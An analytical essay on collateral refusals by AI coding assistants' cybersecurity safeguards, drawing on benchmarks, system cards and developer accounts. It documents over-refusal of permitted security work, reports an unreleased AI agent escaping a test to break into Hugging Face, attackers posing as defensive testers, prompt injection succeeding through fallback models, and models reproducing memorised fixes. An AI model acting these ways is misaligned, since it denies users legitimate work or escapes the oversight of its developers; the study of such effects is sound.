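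The embeddings' high score doesn't rule out a keyword filter either, because embeddings reflect the words in a text as well as its meaning. Two prompts that mention ransomware will usually have similar embeddings. A filter with a list of several hundred security terms might produce refusals that embeddings predict very well. Campbell and colleagues could have tested this with a predictor that used every word in the prompt and ignored word order, but they didn't include one.

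They did find that refused prompts cluster. On average, the models had refused 32.7 per cent of the ten prompts most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3 per cent of the ten most similar to an answered one. Either mechanism could produce that pattern.

The result also comes from 2024 models, so it can't settle whether Matt Suiche was right to suspect keywords in Fable 5's filter. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 returned cybersecurity refusals to some harmless prompts made up mostly of digits. The same forty digits drew no refusals when written without spaces, but 44 per cent of requests failed when the digits were separated by spaces. Checks in November produced no refusals.

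The most likely explanation is that a trained classifier had picked up an accidental association with the layout, which a user could not have guessed. Neither a list of attack words nor a judgement about meaning would explain the result, because no word changed.

### A 2026 benchmark of current models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) is the most useful benchmark for current coding assistants. It contains 430 tasks built from software with known vulnerabilities, each with three separate requests. The first gives the model source code and asks it to find and explain a flaw. The second describes the flaw and asks for a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and the third asks for a working exploit. Saebo and colleagues ran the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, so the results include the effects of the companies' filters. They counted a fallback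 to an older model as a refusal.

Three security experts graded each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still need to do. A proof of concept with the lowest grade only triggers the bug, for instance by crashing a parser. One with the highest grade achieves the attacker's aim or needs only trivial changes to do so. Saebo and colleagues counted requests in the lower two grades as safe, along with all requests for analysis, for a total of 587. Five of the seven closed models (those whose makers don't publish the underlying model) refused between 28 and 62 per cent of these safe requests.

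Those five leading models refused every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts considered low-risk. Developers who have repaired a memory bug often want an input that crashes the old version. Users' complaints barely cover this task, and the refusals are the best evidence so far about it. The benchmark doesn't match the task exactly, because its prompts never mention a repair and a developer may already have a crashing file from a fuzzer.

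The false refusal rate depends on whether low-risk proofs of concept count as legitimate requests. For GPT-6 Astra, it is 28 per cent if they do and about 1 per cent if they don't. Astra refused only five of the 430 requests for analysis. OpenAI intends the public version of Astra to refuse proofs of concept, so most of the refusals behind the 28 per cent figure are deliberate.

Claude Opus 5.5's results are harder to justify, because Anthropic's written rules allow users of the model to scan source code for vulnerabilities. It complied with 37.6 per cent of the safe requests, or about 221, all of them requests for analysis. It must therefore have refused nearly half of the 430 requests to find a flaw in source code, or passed them to an older model.

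Developers probably see a lower rate, because every program in the benchmark contained a genuine flaw and most code that developers scan doesn't. An assistant in the benchmark may also have set off the filter by starting to write attack code to check its findings. Even so, the gap between the rule and the result is very large.

The filters also distinguished poorly between low-risk and high-risk requests. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two closed models that sometimes complied, refused 93.0 per cent of the low-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8 per cent of the high-risk ones. A filter based on what the answer would enable should have refused the high-risk requests more often.

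Pairs of experts gave the same grade 52.5 per cent of the time and agreed on whether a request was safe 82.4 per cent of the time, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes here would look correct to another expert.

Three models with openly available weights refused ten, five and none of the 1,290 requests. They complied with the exploit requests just as readily, so they avoided false refusals without distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones.

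### Claims of authorisation

Developers who expect a refusal often justify their request first. In the competition data, models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts with a justification, against 11.6 per cent of those without. The rates imply that about 135 prompts contained a justification. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learnt to associate justifications with jailbreaks. The second possibility is plausible, given that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they were doing defensive testing.

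The comparison has the same weakness as the one for attack words, since people are more likely to mention permission when they ask for something risky. Campbell and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite refused prompts without the claims of permission, and the group's refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, or about eleven fewer refusals.

This is better evidence, but it lacks a control. If only the refused prompts were rewritten and sent again, the refusal rate could only fall. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those prompts might have succeeded if sent again unchanged. The one rewritten prompt in the study also had changes besides the removal of a claim of permission. "Competition try-out" became "challenge", and the purpose changed from training "cyber athletes" to improving the user's own skills.

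Saebo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on five models. They took 50 of their tasks and put one of four explanations before each request: that it was for university coursework, that a security team was checking its own software, that it was for a penetration test with written permission, or that it was part of a benchmark. Because the tasks stayed the same, their difficulty couldn't explain any change in refusal rates.

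The explanations made little difference for Opus 4.8, GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They lowered Opus 5.5's compliance with safe requests from 53.4 per cent to between 37.0 and 50.7 per cent, depending on the version of the explanation. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, they lowered the refusal rate on risky requests from 54.5 per cent to between 20.8 and 50.6 per cent.

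The 2024 finding therefore holds for some current models but isn't a general rule. The smaller changes may be due to chance, since the test was a single run of 50 tasks. A developer using Opus 5.5 would probably do better to describe the technical task and leave out the justification. Terra's behaviour shows why companies can't simply train models to trust these justifications, since an attacker can type the same sentence. Verifying users separately avoids relying on what they write in the prompt.

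### What the prompt sets miss about coding

Most of the competition prompts concerned running computer systems rather than writing software. The study's eight categories include firewall configuration, password management, network scanning and log analysis. Hardening is the category closest to secure development, but in these prompts it mostly means changing the settings of a server under attack. The 43.8 per cent refusal rate for hardening is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse to add a length check to a parser.

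Single prompts also leave out the repository. In a real session, the surrounding files could make it clear that the developer is repairing their own program, or could trigger a filter themselves. When Saebo and colleagues kept the same conversation going across requests, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 41 times, compared with 44 when each request started a new conversation. This suggests context may matter less than expected, but it is one small test of a model with a relatively permissive filter.

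The largest omission in older studies is the product around the model, including its filters and fallbacks. In CyberDualEval, these produced 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, or 99.5 per cent. A study that tested the same models without them would have found hardly any refusals. Companies can also change a filter without changing the model's name, so a published rate may be out of date within weeks.

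Even CyberDualEval includes only requests to find, demonstrate and exploit flaws, whereas developers usually want them fixed. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) includes repairs, but it scores whole coding tasks by whether the finished work is correct.

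## Measuring lost work in real coding tasks

A coding assistant may call the model hundreds of times during one task. One blocked call may ruin the task or only delay the developer by a few seconds, so the share of calls blocked is a poor measure of how much work is lost.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one call in a thousand. A developer asks the assistant to repair an image parser, and it makes 200 calls as it reads files, edits code and runs tests. If each call carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

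```
1 - 0.999^200 = about 18%
```

Someone who runs ten such tasks a week makes 2,000 calls and has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that week. The company could truthfully report that its filter leaves 99.9 per cent of legitimate calls alone, even though the filter would interrupt most heavy users in a typical week.

### How flags cluster

In practice the risk is far from independent. For the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic ran several models on FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 hard tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering, including computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Each model attempted every task five times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives these results, in which a trial is one attempt at one task:

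| Model | Calls flagged | Trials with a flag | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none | 37.5% |

Although 42 per cent of Fable 5's calls were flagged, 74 per cent of its trials had no flags. If flags fell at random, the chance of even a ten-call trial having none would be about 1 in 230. Most of the flags must have come in long runs within the same trials, as one would expect if the assistant kept resending a passage that triggered the classifier.

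The affected trials were also longer. They made up 26 per cent of the trials but contained at least 42 per cent of all calls, so they must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the rest. Longer tasks give a classifier more to flag, and Opus 4.8, which took over after a flag, may have needed more steps to make progress. Anthropic's wording could also mean that the classifiers flagged 42 per cent of the calls within the affected trials. The overall rate would then be lower, but the flags would still be heavily clustered.

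The 26 per cent of trials that were flagged amount to about 96 of 370. Because each task was attempted five times, those trials could all have come from as few as 20 of the 74 tasks. Opus 5's roughly 15 flagged trials could have come from just three tasks. In that case, most developers would never notice Opus 5's filter, but anyone whose work resembled one of those three tasks would trigger it almost every time.

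Some of Fable 5's flags probably came from its broad biology filter rather than its cybersecurity restrictions, since some tasks were in computational biology.

### Company figures from everyday use

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions had fallbacks. That figure counts a session with fifty fallbacks the same as a session with one. Anthropic didn't define a session, which could be a single question or a day's work in Claude Code. The figure came from early data and combined cybersecurity fallbacks with those for biology, chemistry and distillation.

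The figure of "fewer than 5 per cent of sessions" also includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It averages over everyone who used the model, so it isn't a rate for security work either. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions had a fallback, which is consistent with the figure. If 100 of the sessions involved security and 30 of those had a fallback, the rate would be 30 per cent for security work and about 1 per cent for everything else. If attackers ran 10 of those 30 sessions and no others, the filter would have interrupted 20 of 90 legitimate security sessions, or 22 per cent.

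Anthropic published a more informative pair of numbers about a different safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The safeguard would have affected 30 per cent of those organisations' requests if they sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, but 3 per cent if they were heavy users who sent 1 per cent of it. A comparable pair of numbers for cybersecurity would be very useful, but none exists.

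Most of the later figures are reductions. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. The FrontierBench results are in line with this, since a drop from 26 to 4 per cent of trials is also a reduction of about 85 per cent.

The 60 per cent drop in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 was part of a wider reduction. Pogorelec reports that biology blocks fell by about 40 per cent and all blocks by about 55 per cent in the same early tests, which covered Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. If cybersecurity and biology made up nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity, since that mix gives an overall drop of 55 per cent.

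This figure counts blocks, so how they cluster within sessions matters here too. If ten sessions had ten blocks each, Anthropic could cut the total from 100 to 45 by clearing five or six sessions completely, or by leaving four or five blocks in every session. In the second case, just as many developers would still be interrupted. A classifier that stopped repeatedly flagging the same passage would produce this kind of reduction.

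Anthropic's closest measure of a false positive rate for security work is a test in the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of these the new classifiers blocked. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, and Anthropic expected users to have a similar experience to the one they had with earlier Opus models.

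Purely defensive sessions are the right denominator, but the sample has two gaps. It left out developers who had already given up on using Claude for security work. The language model that sorted the sessions may also make the same mistakes as the classifiers. If both mistook a crash reproduction for an attack, Anthropic would have dropped the session from the test instead of counting it as a false positive.

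### Benchmarks that the blocks disturbed

In June 2026, several outside evaluators couldn't test Fable 5 cleanly because its classifiers kept intervening. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Most of the evaluators used the API, which doesn't automatically fall back to another model, so they had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer.

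Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are companies that benchmark AI models, and Agents' Last Exam is a test of long tasks for AI agents.

| Test | Share affected | Score with Opus 4.8's answers | Score on another basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | 64.9 | Not reported |
| Vals Index | Not reported | 75.14% | 74.92% with refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | At least 37.6% of questions | 93.18% | 55.56% with refusals as failures |
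| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The 37.6 per cent is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, which is the gap between the scores with and without the fallback. Fable 5 came second on Vals AI's ranking with the fallback and 94th without it. Users with automatic fallback would have lost very little on these questions, while users without it would have lost two correct answers in five.

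The overall Vals Index hardly changed, so refusals must have been rare or unimportant on most of the work it covers. But Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Agents' Last Exam is closer to a coding session, because the switch to Opus 4.8 could come in the middle of a task. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0 per cent overall. If both of its figures cover the same tasks as Fable 5's, the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over were no harder for GPT-5.5, so the change of model, rather than harder tasks, probably caused most of the lower pass rate.

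The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, however. If Opus 4.8 had taken over in 35 per cent of the tasks, the combined pass rate would be about 21 per cent. The reported 22.0 per cent implies that it took over in closer to 15 per cent. The evaluators may have defined the groups differently for different figures, so the five-point drop is only a rough estimate.

### Endor Labs' vulnerability-fixing tasks

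Endor Labs measured repairs to insecure code, which none of those tests did, and found no blocks. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026), published the day after the model's release, reports the company's test of Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks taken from real vulnerabilities in open-source software. Endor runs two sets of tests on each finished patch, one to check that the program works (FuncPass) and one to check that the vulnerability is gone (SecPass). Fable 5 scored 59.8 per cent on FuncPass and 19.0 per cent on SecPass.

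Endor inspected the conversations and found no refusals, policy errors or cybersecurity flags. If more than about 1.5 per cent of such tasks were blocked, a run of 200 without a block would be unlikely. On FrontierBench, by contrast, the same model's classifiers interfered in a quarter of the science and engineering trials.

There are two reasons for caution. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Endor's search for cybersecurity flags would probably have caught these events, but a check of the conversation text alone could have missed them. The tasks may also have been worded in a way that doesn't trigger a filter. For python-rsa, an encryption library, neither the task description nor the code mentioned the vulnerability's CVE number. A developer who pastes in a security advisory and a crash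 log gives the classifier much more that it could flag.

The low security score has other causes. Fifteen runs exceeded the 40-minute limit, which Compagna attributes to the model's long reasoning. Two of them still passed the security tests, and if the other thirteen had too, the score would have risen by only about seven points. Endor also disqualified solutions in 38 tasks for cheating. In 33 of these, the model had reproduced the published fix from its training data, once including the original programmer's comments.

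Endor Labs repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* puts the model level with Fable 5.1 on security. Its median time per task was 1.9 minutes, compared with 7.2 for Fable 5.1. Endor removed 63 memorised solutions. If cybersecurity blocks had been holding Fable 5.1's score down, cutting them by more than half should have raised the score. The big improvement came between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and fewer blocks can't explain that either if Fable 5 had none on these tasks.

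Endor sells tools that find and fix security problems in code, including AI-written code, so it benefits when assistants look insecure. That is a reason to be careful with the SecPass scores, but there is much less reason to doubt the finding that nothing was blocked, which doesn't help Endor's sales and contradicted what many users were saying that week.

### Comparing the same task with and without the filter

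A researcher could measure the loss directly by running each task with the safeguards on and off and comparing the finished work. Running the fallback model alone would give an upper limit on the loss. Suppose a model repairs 60 of 100 flaws with the safeguards off and 56 with them on, and the fallback model repairs 40. The safeguards then reduce the number of repairs by 4, and would reduce it by 20 if every task went to the fallback model from the start.

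Each patch needs both kinds of test that Endor uses, because a patch that makes the parser reject every image would close the overflow but leave the program unusable. The researcher should also time the whole job, including any time a person spends restarting it, because many blocks delay a repair without preventing it.

Anthropic is well placed to measure lost work because it can compare Fable with Mythos. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that they have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so only the safeguards differ. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks cover much the same fields as FrontierBench, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 55.8 per cent.

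The software blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's footnote to these scores in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The footnote attributes the gap to tasks where Anthropic's "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened." None of the fields is cybersecurity, so paddo attributes the 5.1-point loss to false alarms. That is probably right, and the figure is the best available estimate of work lost to cyber safeguards, even though the work wasn't secure development. The released version might lose less, since the footnote refers to "earlier" safeguards.

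The estimate is also less precise than paddo implies. Each score has a standard error of about two points, which paddo takes to mean that the gap is real. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 11 points. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which should narrow the interval somewhat. Anthropic can also see where the safeguards intervened, so its explanation deserves more weight than it would on the statistics alone.

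Frequent blocks can cause only a small loss of work. In a review of the system card for the original Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9 per cent of the model's trials on an earlier Terminal-Bench hit a refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Yet Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on almost every coding test. Opus 4.8 could evidently finish many of the tasks it took over. On harder tasks, the same share of fallbacks would cause a larger loss.

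The measured loss also depends on how interventions are scored. On two other benchmarks, which test computer use and business tasks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards intervened, as paddo notes. That rule suits a company whose software has no fallback model, but it overstates the loss for a developer in Claude Code, where another model normally takes over.

### Weaker help that nobody notices

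A safeguard that weakens an answer without telling the developer may do more damage than one that visibly blocks the request. The developer could accept a patch that prevents the crash caused by the one file in the test folder but still lets a slightly different file trigger the overflow, and nobody would connect the flaw with the safeguard.

Anthropic deliberately built a safeguard that at first limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user, though it applied to frontier language model development rather than cybersecurity. After objections, Anthropic changed the safeguard to fall back to an Opus model and promised to notify users every time. Before that change, a researcher could not have detected the safeguard by counting refusals, because it produced none.

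Logs showing which model wrote each answer would reveal a silent fallback to another model, but not deliberately vague answers. The only reliable way to find those is to compare the finished work with and without the safeguard, including on tasks where the safeguard didn't seem to intervene.

Ordinary tests can also miss the loss of security when requests go to an older fallback model. Older models tend to be less resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in web pages or files that the assistant reads. In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on coding agents, 64 per cent of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. paddo reports that every successful attack came through the fallback's responses, and that none of the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself was compromised.

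The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback, because the classifiers had probably sent it the more dangerous requests. The test also consisted of attacks, so 64 per cent is far above what a developer would see. But if a session falls back while the assistant is reading untrusted files, the developer may get a less secure and less capable assistant, and a test of the finished patch wouldn't detect the difference in security.

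### A test with matched pairs

Much of the disagreement about collateral refusal comes from comparing different kinds of work. Security tasks may fail more often because a filter interferes or because they are harder. Complaints and ordinary benchmarks don't separate these two causes, but a test with matched pairs could.

Each pair would contain a neutral task and a security task in the same repository. In an image parser, the neutral task might be to fix a length calculation that cuts off the last row of some valid images. The security task would be to fix a similar calculation that makes the parser write past the end of a buffer when it reads a malformed image. Both bugs would be in the same file and need fixes of about the same size, and both requests would include a failing test and a short bug report.

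The assistant should have the full repository and be able to run the tests, because a prompt with only the faulty function could leave out most of what triggers a classifier. Using the same repository for both tasks also keeps the surrounding files constant. If the neutral task is also blocked, the trigger is probably in those files.

Tasks that look equally difficult may not be, which the researcher can check by running both sets with the safeguards off. Suppose the model then completes 62 per cent of the neutral tasks and 58 per cent of the security tasks, so the security tasks are slightly harder. If the figures with safeguards on are 61 and 47 per cent, the gap has grown from 4 points to 14, and the safeguards account for the additional 10.

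Most of the grading would rely on hidden tests. Experts would then check whether each security patch had removed the flaw or only stopped the known example. They should see the final code without knowing which model wrote it, whether the safeguards were on, or whether a block had occurred. Otherwise an expert who dislikes the filters might mark the interrupted work more harshly. The experts would also need to confirm that every security task was legitimate, because Saebo's graders disagreed about that fairly often.

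A third version of each task could test whether vocabulary causes the blocks. It would keep the same files, including the buffer bug, so that only the request changed. The request would describe the bug in plain terms, as a picture that makes the program write to the wrong place. If the blocks disappeared, the wording of the request would be responsible. If they persisted, the filter would be reacting to the code, the test output or the nature of the repair.

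All the versions should run in random order during the same few days, because companies can adjust a filter at any time. Outsiders also can't turn the safeguards off, which is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic could run the test with Mythos, or give a trusted evaluator access to it. Without that access, an evaluator could use an unfiltered open model to check whether the paired tasks are equally hard, but tasks that are equally hard for one model may not be for another.

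#### How many pairs

Suppose the pairs are equally difficult and the assistant, with its safeguards on, completes 60 per cent of the neutral tasks and 50 per cent of the security tasks. Pairs in which it completes both or neither don't help to show a difference. Say it completes only the neutral task in 20 per cent of pairs and only the security task in 10 per cent, so that the outcomes differ in 30 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the ten-point gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test needs roughly:

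```
pairs = 7.84 x 0.30 / 0.10^2 = about 235
```

The 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 384 tasks of each kind. Correcting for unequal difficulty with a second set of runs adds random variation and could double the number of pairs needed to about 470. That would take 1,880 runs and cost around $19,000 if each run costs $10, plus the experts' time.

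Detecting smaller effects takes many more pairs, about 940 for a five-point gap under the same assumptions. Repeating the same tasks helps much less than writing new ones, because a task that is blocked once is likely to be blocked again. Running 47 pairs five times each produces 235 results, but if repeated attempts have a correlation of 0.8, those results provide only about as much information as 56 independent pairs.

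This approach becomes impractical for a filter that rarely intervenes. If blocks affected 4 per cent of security tasks and cut the chance of success in those from 60 to 30 per cent, the average success rate would fall by 1.2 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take more than 16,000 pairs. It would take far less work to run 1,000 legitimate security tasks, find the 40 or so with a block in the logs, and rerun those several times with the safeguards on and off. That would give a good estimate of how much the recorded blocks reduce the chance of success, but it would miss any weakening that the logs didn't record.

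## What developers do after a block

A benchmark run ends when the assistant stops, but a developer can still try something else. Depending on what they try, a mistaken block either delays them by a few minutes or leaves a flaw in the software.

While working on a product in November 2026, senior product engineer Herman Õunapuu asked Claude Code for easy security improvements. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it when Õunapuu told it to go ahead. According to Õunapuu's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), the engineer read Anthropic's requirements for verified access and turned instead to open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as the Chinese GLM 5.3. Õunapuu used them to prove that the flaw was real, fix it and check the fix.

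Any programmer can write a one-line fix by hand. It is harder to check whether the flaw mattered and whether the fix removed it, and those checks look the most like an attack.

The post is angry and gives only one side, and outsiders can't see the conversation. It is still unusually informative because it follows a flaw in an ordinary developer's code from discovery to repair, while most complaints end with the error message.

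Blocked developers have seven main options:

| Response | What happens to the code |
|---|---|
| Accept the fallback model's answer | A weaker model writes or reviews it |
| Reword the request | The same model works on it, perhaps with less information about the problem |
| Restart the session | The same model works on it without its earlier analysis |
| Switch to another model | A rival's model or an open-weight one works on it |
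| Do the work by hand | The result depends on the developer's skill and time |
| Apply for verified access | The flaw stays until approval arrives, unless the developer fixes it another way |
| Drop the task | The flaw stays |

### Staying with the same assistant

Developers using Claude Code probably most often accept the fallback, because the switch is automatic. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, on the company's tests of Fable 5. Routine defensive terms, such as "CVEs" and "impact analysis", frequently sent Khera's team to Opus 4.8. This is fair evidence that security teams met fallbacks, but Khera gives no counts and doesn't describe what Opus missed, so it doesn't show how good the resulting work was.

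Switching to an older model may not help. Õunapuu sometimes needs to know whether a published exploit could be adapted to attack the company's own services. Claude suggested an older model for that work, but by Õunapuu's account, that model still tried to prevent it.

Some developers respond by explaining their purpose more fully. In April 2026, a user building tools to audit the output of an AI system that analyses surveillance footage described a block in the Cursor forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*. The user decided that the block had been reasonable but badly communicated. Adding an example that made the purpose clear allowed the work to continue, and the user thought Claude's answers improved as well. Another user replied that their own prompts were so innocuous that there was nothing left to clarify.

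That is one success on a project that wasn't security work, and the same request might have gone through on a second try anyway. In the controlled test by Saebo and colleagues, explanations made little difference to most models and made Opus 5.5 slightly less willing to help.

Rewording a blocked request can also lead to a worse fix. A developer wary of mentioning security may report an overflow in an image parser as an ordinary crash. The assistant then has less reason to consider that an attacker could send other malformed images, and may fix only the example it was given. No study has measured how often this happens.

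A developer who starts over after a block loses the assistant's earlier reasoning. PiunikaWeb reported that the exploit developers blocked in April had to start from scratch, which one person in the field called "absolutely obnoxious". Their sessions can hold details about one program gathered over days, so they can lose much more than someone fixing a missing length check would.

### Switching to another model

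Cursor offers several companies' models, so users can switch in a few seconds. In the April thread, Cursor's staff told blocked users to try Opus 4.6 or GPT-5, or to apply to Anthropic for verification if their work did involve security. One user, whose last blocked prompt to Claude was "hello!", had already switched to GPT. They were building a work scheduler for an assembly line.

The strongest evidence of switching comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its production systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model Õunapuu used, on the company's own machines to analyse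 more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face published this first-hand account within days. But the work was incident response rather than programming, and logs of a live attack are among the most suspicious text a defender could submit. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

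The intruder turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's Talos security group, Bianco (2026) says the change of model delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't give the length of any delay, and says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

Bianco reasonably doubts that most organisations could have switched models during a break-in as quickly as Hugging Face did, since working with open models is Hugging Face's business. Õunapuu's experience suggests that switching is easier for everyday coding, because other companies will host the open model.

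The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that some security teams also turn to local open models after another refusal from a cloud service. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, argues that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, says his company does its vulnerability research and exploit development on local systems, but gives confidentiality as the reason. An unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might well keep that work local even if cloud models never refused its requests.

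Usage figures also don't show why developers switch models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that GLM-5.2 rose quickly on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The story also says that Chinese open models cost less and are nearly as good at coding, and either advantage could explain the rise.

The effect on the code depends on how good the replacement model is. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, switching makes little difference to a developer fixing a simple flaw, but is still a disadvantage when looking for the subtlest flaws in a large program.

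### Working by hand

Bianco, an experienced practitioner, says that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, but gives no figures. Bianco also advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse, which would begin to provide some.

Experiments don't clearly show that developers write less secure code without an AI assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure solution either way, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

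Both studies offer only indirect evidence, because their participants were writing new code, whereas a blocked developer may be repairing a flaw the assistant has just found. The assistant in the 2023 study was also far weaker than today's assistants. The strongest models can now find hundreds of flaws in a browser as heavily tested as Firefox, so a developer who goes back to manual work loses more than these results imply.

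### Applying for verified access

Õunapuu did not apply because it would mean waiting several business days, losing any exemption from data retention, and providing an identity document, with a chance of still being rejected. The application would take far longer than a one-line fix. A security team that was blocked every day would have more reason to apply.

OpenAI announced on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, that it had given Hugging Face verified access through its trusted access programme. A provider can act this quickly when its own model has caused a breach and the victim is well known, but other developers can't infer much about their own wait from this case.

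Developers may still face refusals after they are approved. According to InternetUA, verified professionals complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a cut-down answer on another and a refusal on a third. The article doesn't say who reported this or how often it happened.

### Researchers' reactions to Fable 5

The security researchers who reacted publicly to Fable 5 in June 2026 mostly gave opinions of the filter and said little about what they did next. In a typical complaint, Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking for secure code got users downgraded. Khera objected that the safeguards locked professionals out "precisely when their work demands it most", but expected the safeguards to improve.

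Others thought the safeguards were too weak. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, told Mitchell that safeguards on language models don't survive "even the laziest adversary" and that attackers had had equivalent tools for months. Melissa Bischoping, who heads threat research at the security company Tanium, was milder. She compared the safeguards to highway barriers, which stop most people from drifting off the road by accident, though a determined driver can break through.

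After the US government's export controls took Fable 5 offline, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter demanding its return. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that the ban weakened defenders while GLM-5.2 took Fable 5's place. The letter concerned the loss of the whole model, so it is poor evidence about individual blocks. If anything, it suggests that many defenders found Fable 5 useful even with its filters on, since they were asking for that version back.

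### How often developers drop the work

No published study measures how often developers abandon security work after a block. Existing surveys, usage data and experiments cover related questions. None of the people quoted above reports dropping a repair, but that is weak evidence that this is rare, because developers who give up and move on have little reason to post about it.

The missing figure is the share of blocked repairs that developers abandon, and it matters more than almost any other number in the argument over these restrictions. Suppose filters wrongly interrupt 1,000 repairs. If developers abandon 1 per cent of them, ten flaws remain, and if they abandon 20 per cent, 200 remain. A delay is much less serious. Gidi Cohen, head of the security company Bonfy.AI, notes that, according to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by its model takes about two weeks to patch on average. An hour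 lost to a block adds about 0.3 per cent to that time.

How often developers give up after a block probably varies a lot by task. They will usually finish a repair that a customer is waiting for, even if an AI tool blocks the request. They may be more likely to drop optional work, such as a fuzz harness they thought of writing on a quiet afternoon. Õunapuu began "half-seriously", after news that hackers had tampered with the freezers at an Estonian supermarket, and a less stubborn person might have given up.

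AI companies could check their logs to see whether a blocked repair later appears in the same repository, but they would wrongly count repairs finished with a rival's model as dropped. An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could hire developers to work through a list of improvements to a program, show half the developers a block notice during the security task, and inspect everyone's work at the end of the week. The list should contain more work than anyone can finish, because developers in real jobs can always switch to another task.

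#### Security tools with many false alarms

Developers have long ignored security tools that are wrong too often. Static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it, are the best-studied case. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All of them thought the tools were beneficial, but false positives and badly presented warnings discouraged their use. For this reason, Google's engineers kept the share of warnings that developers saw no reason to act on below about 10 per cent, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) by Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues.

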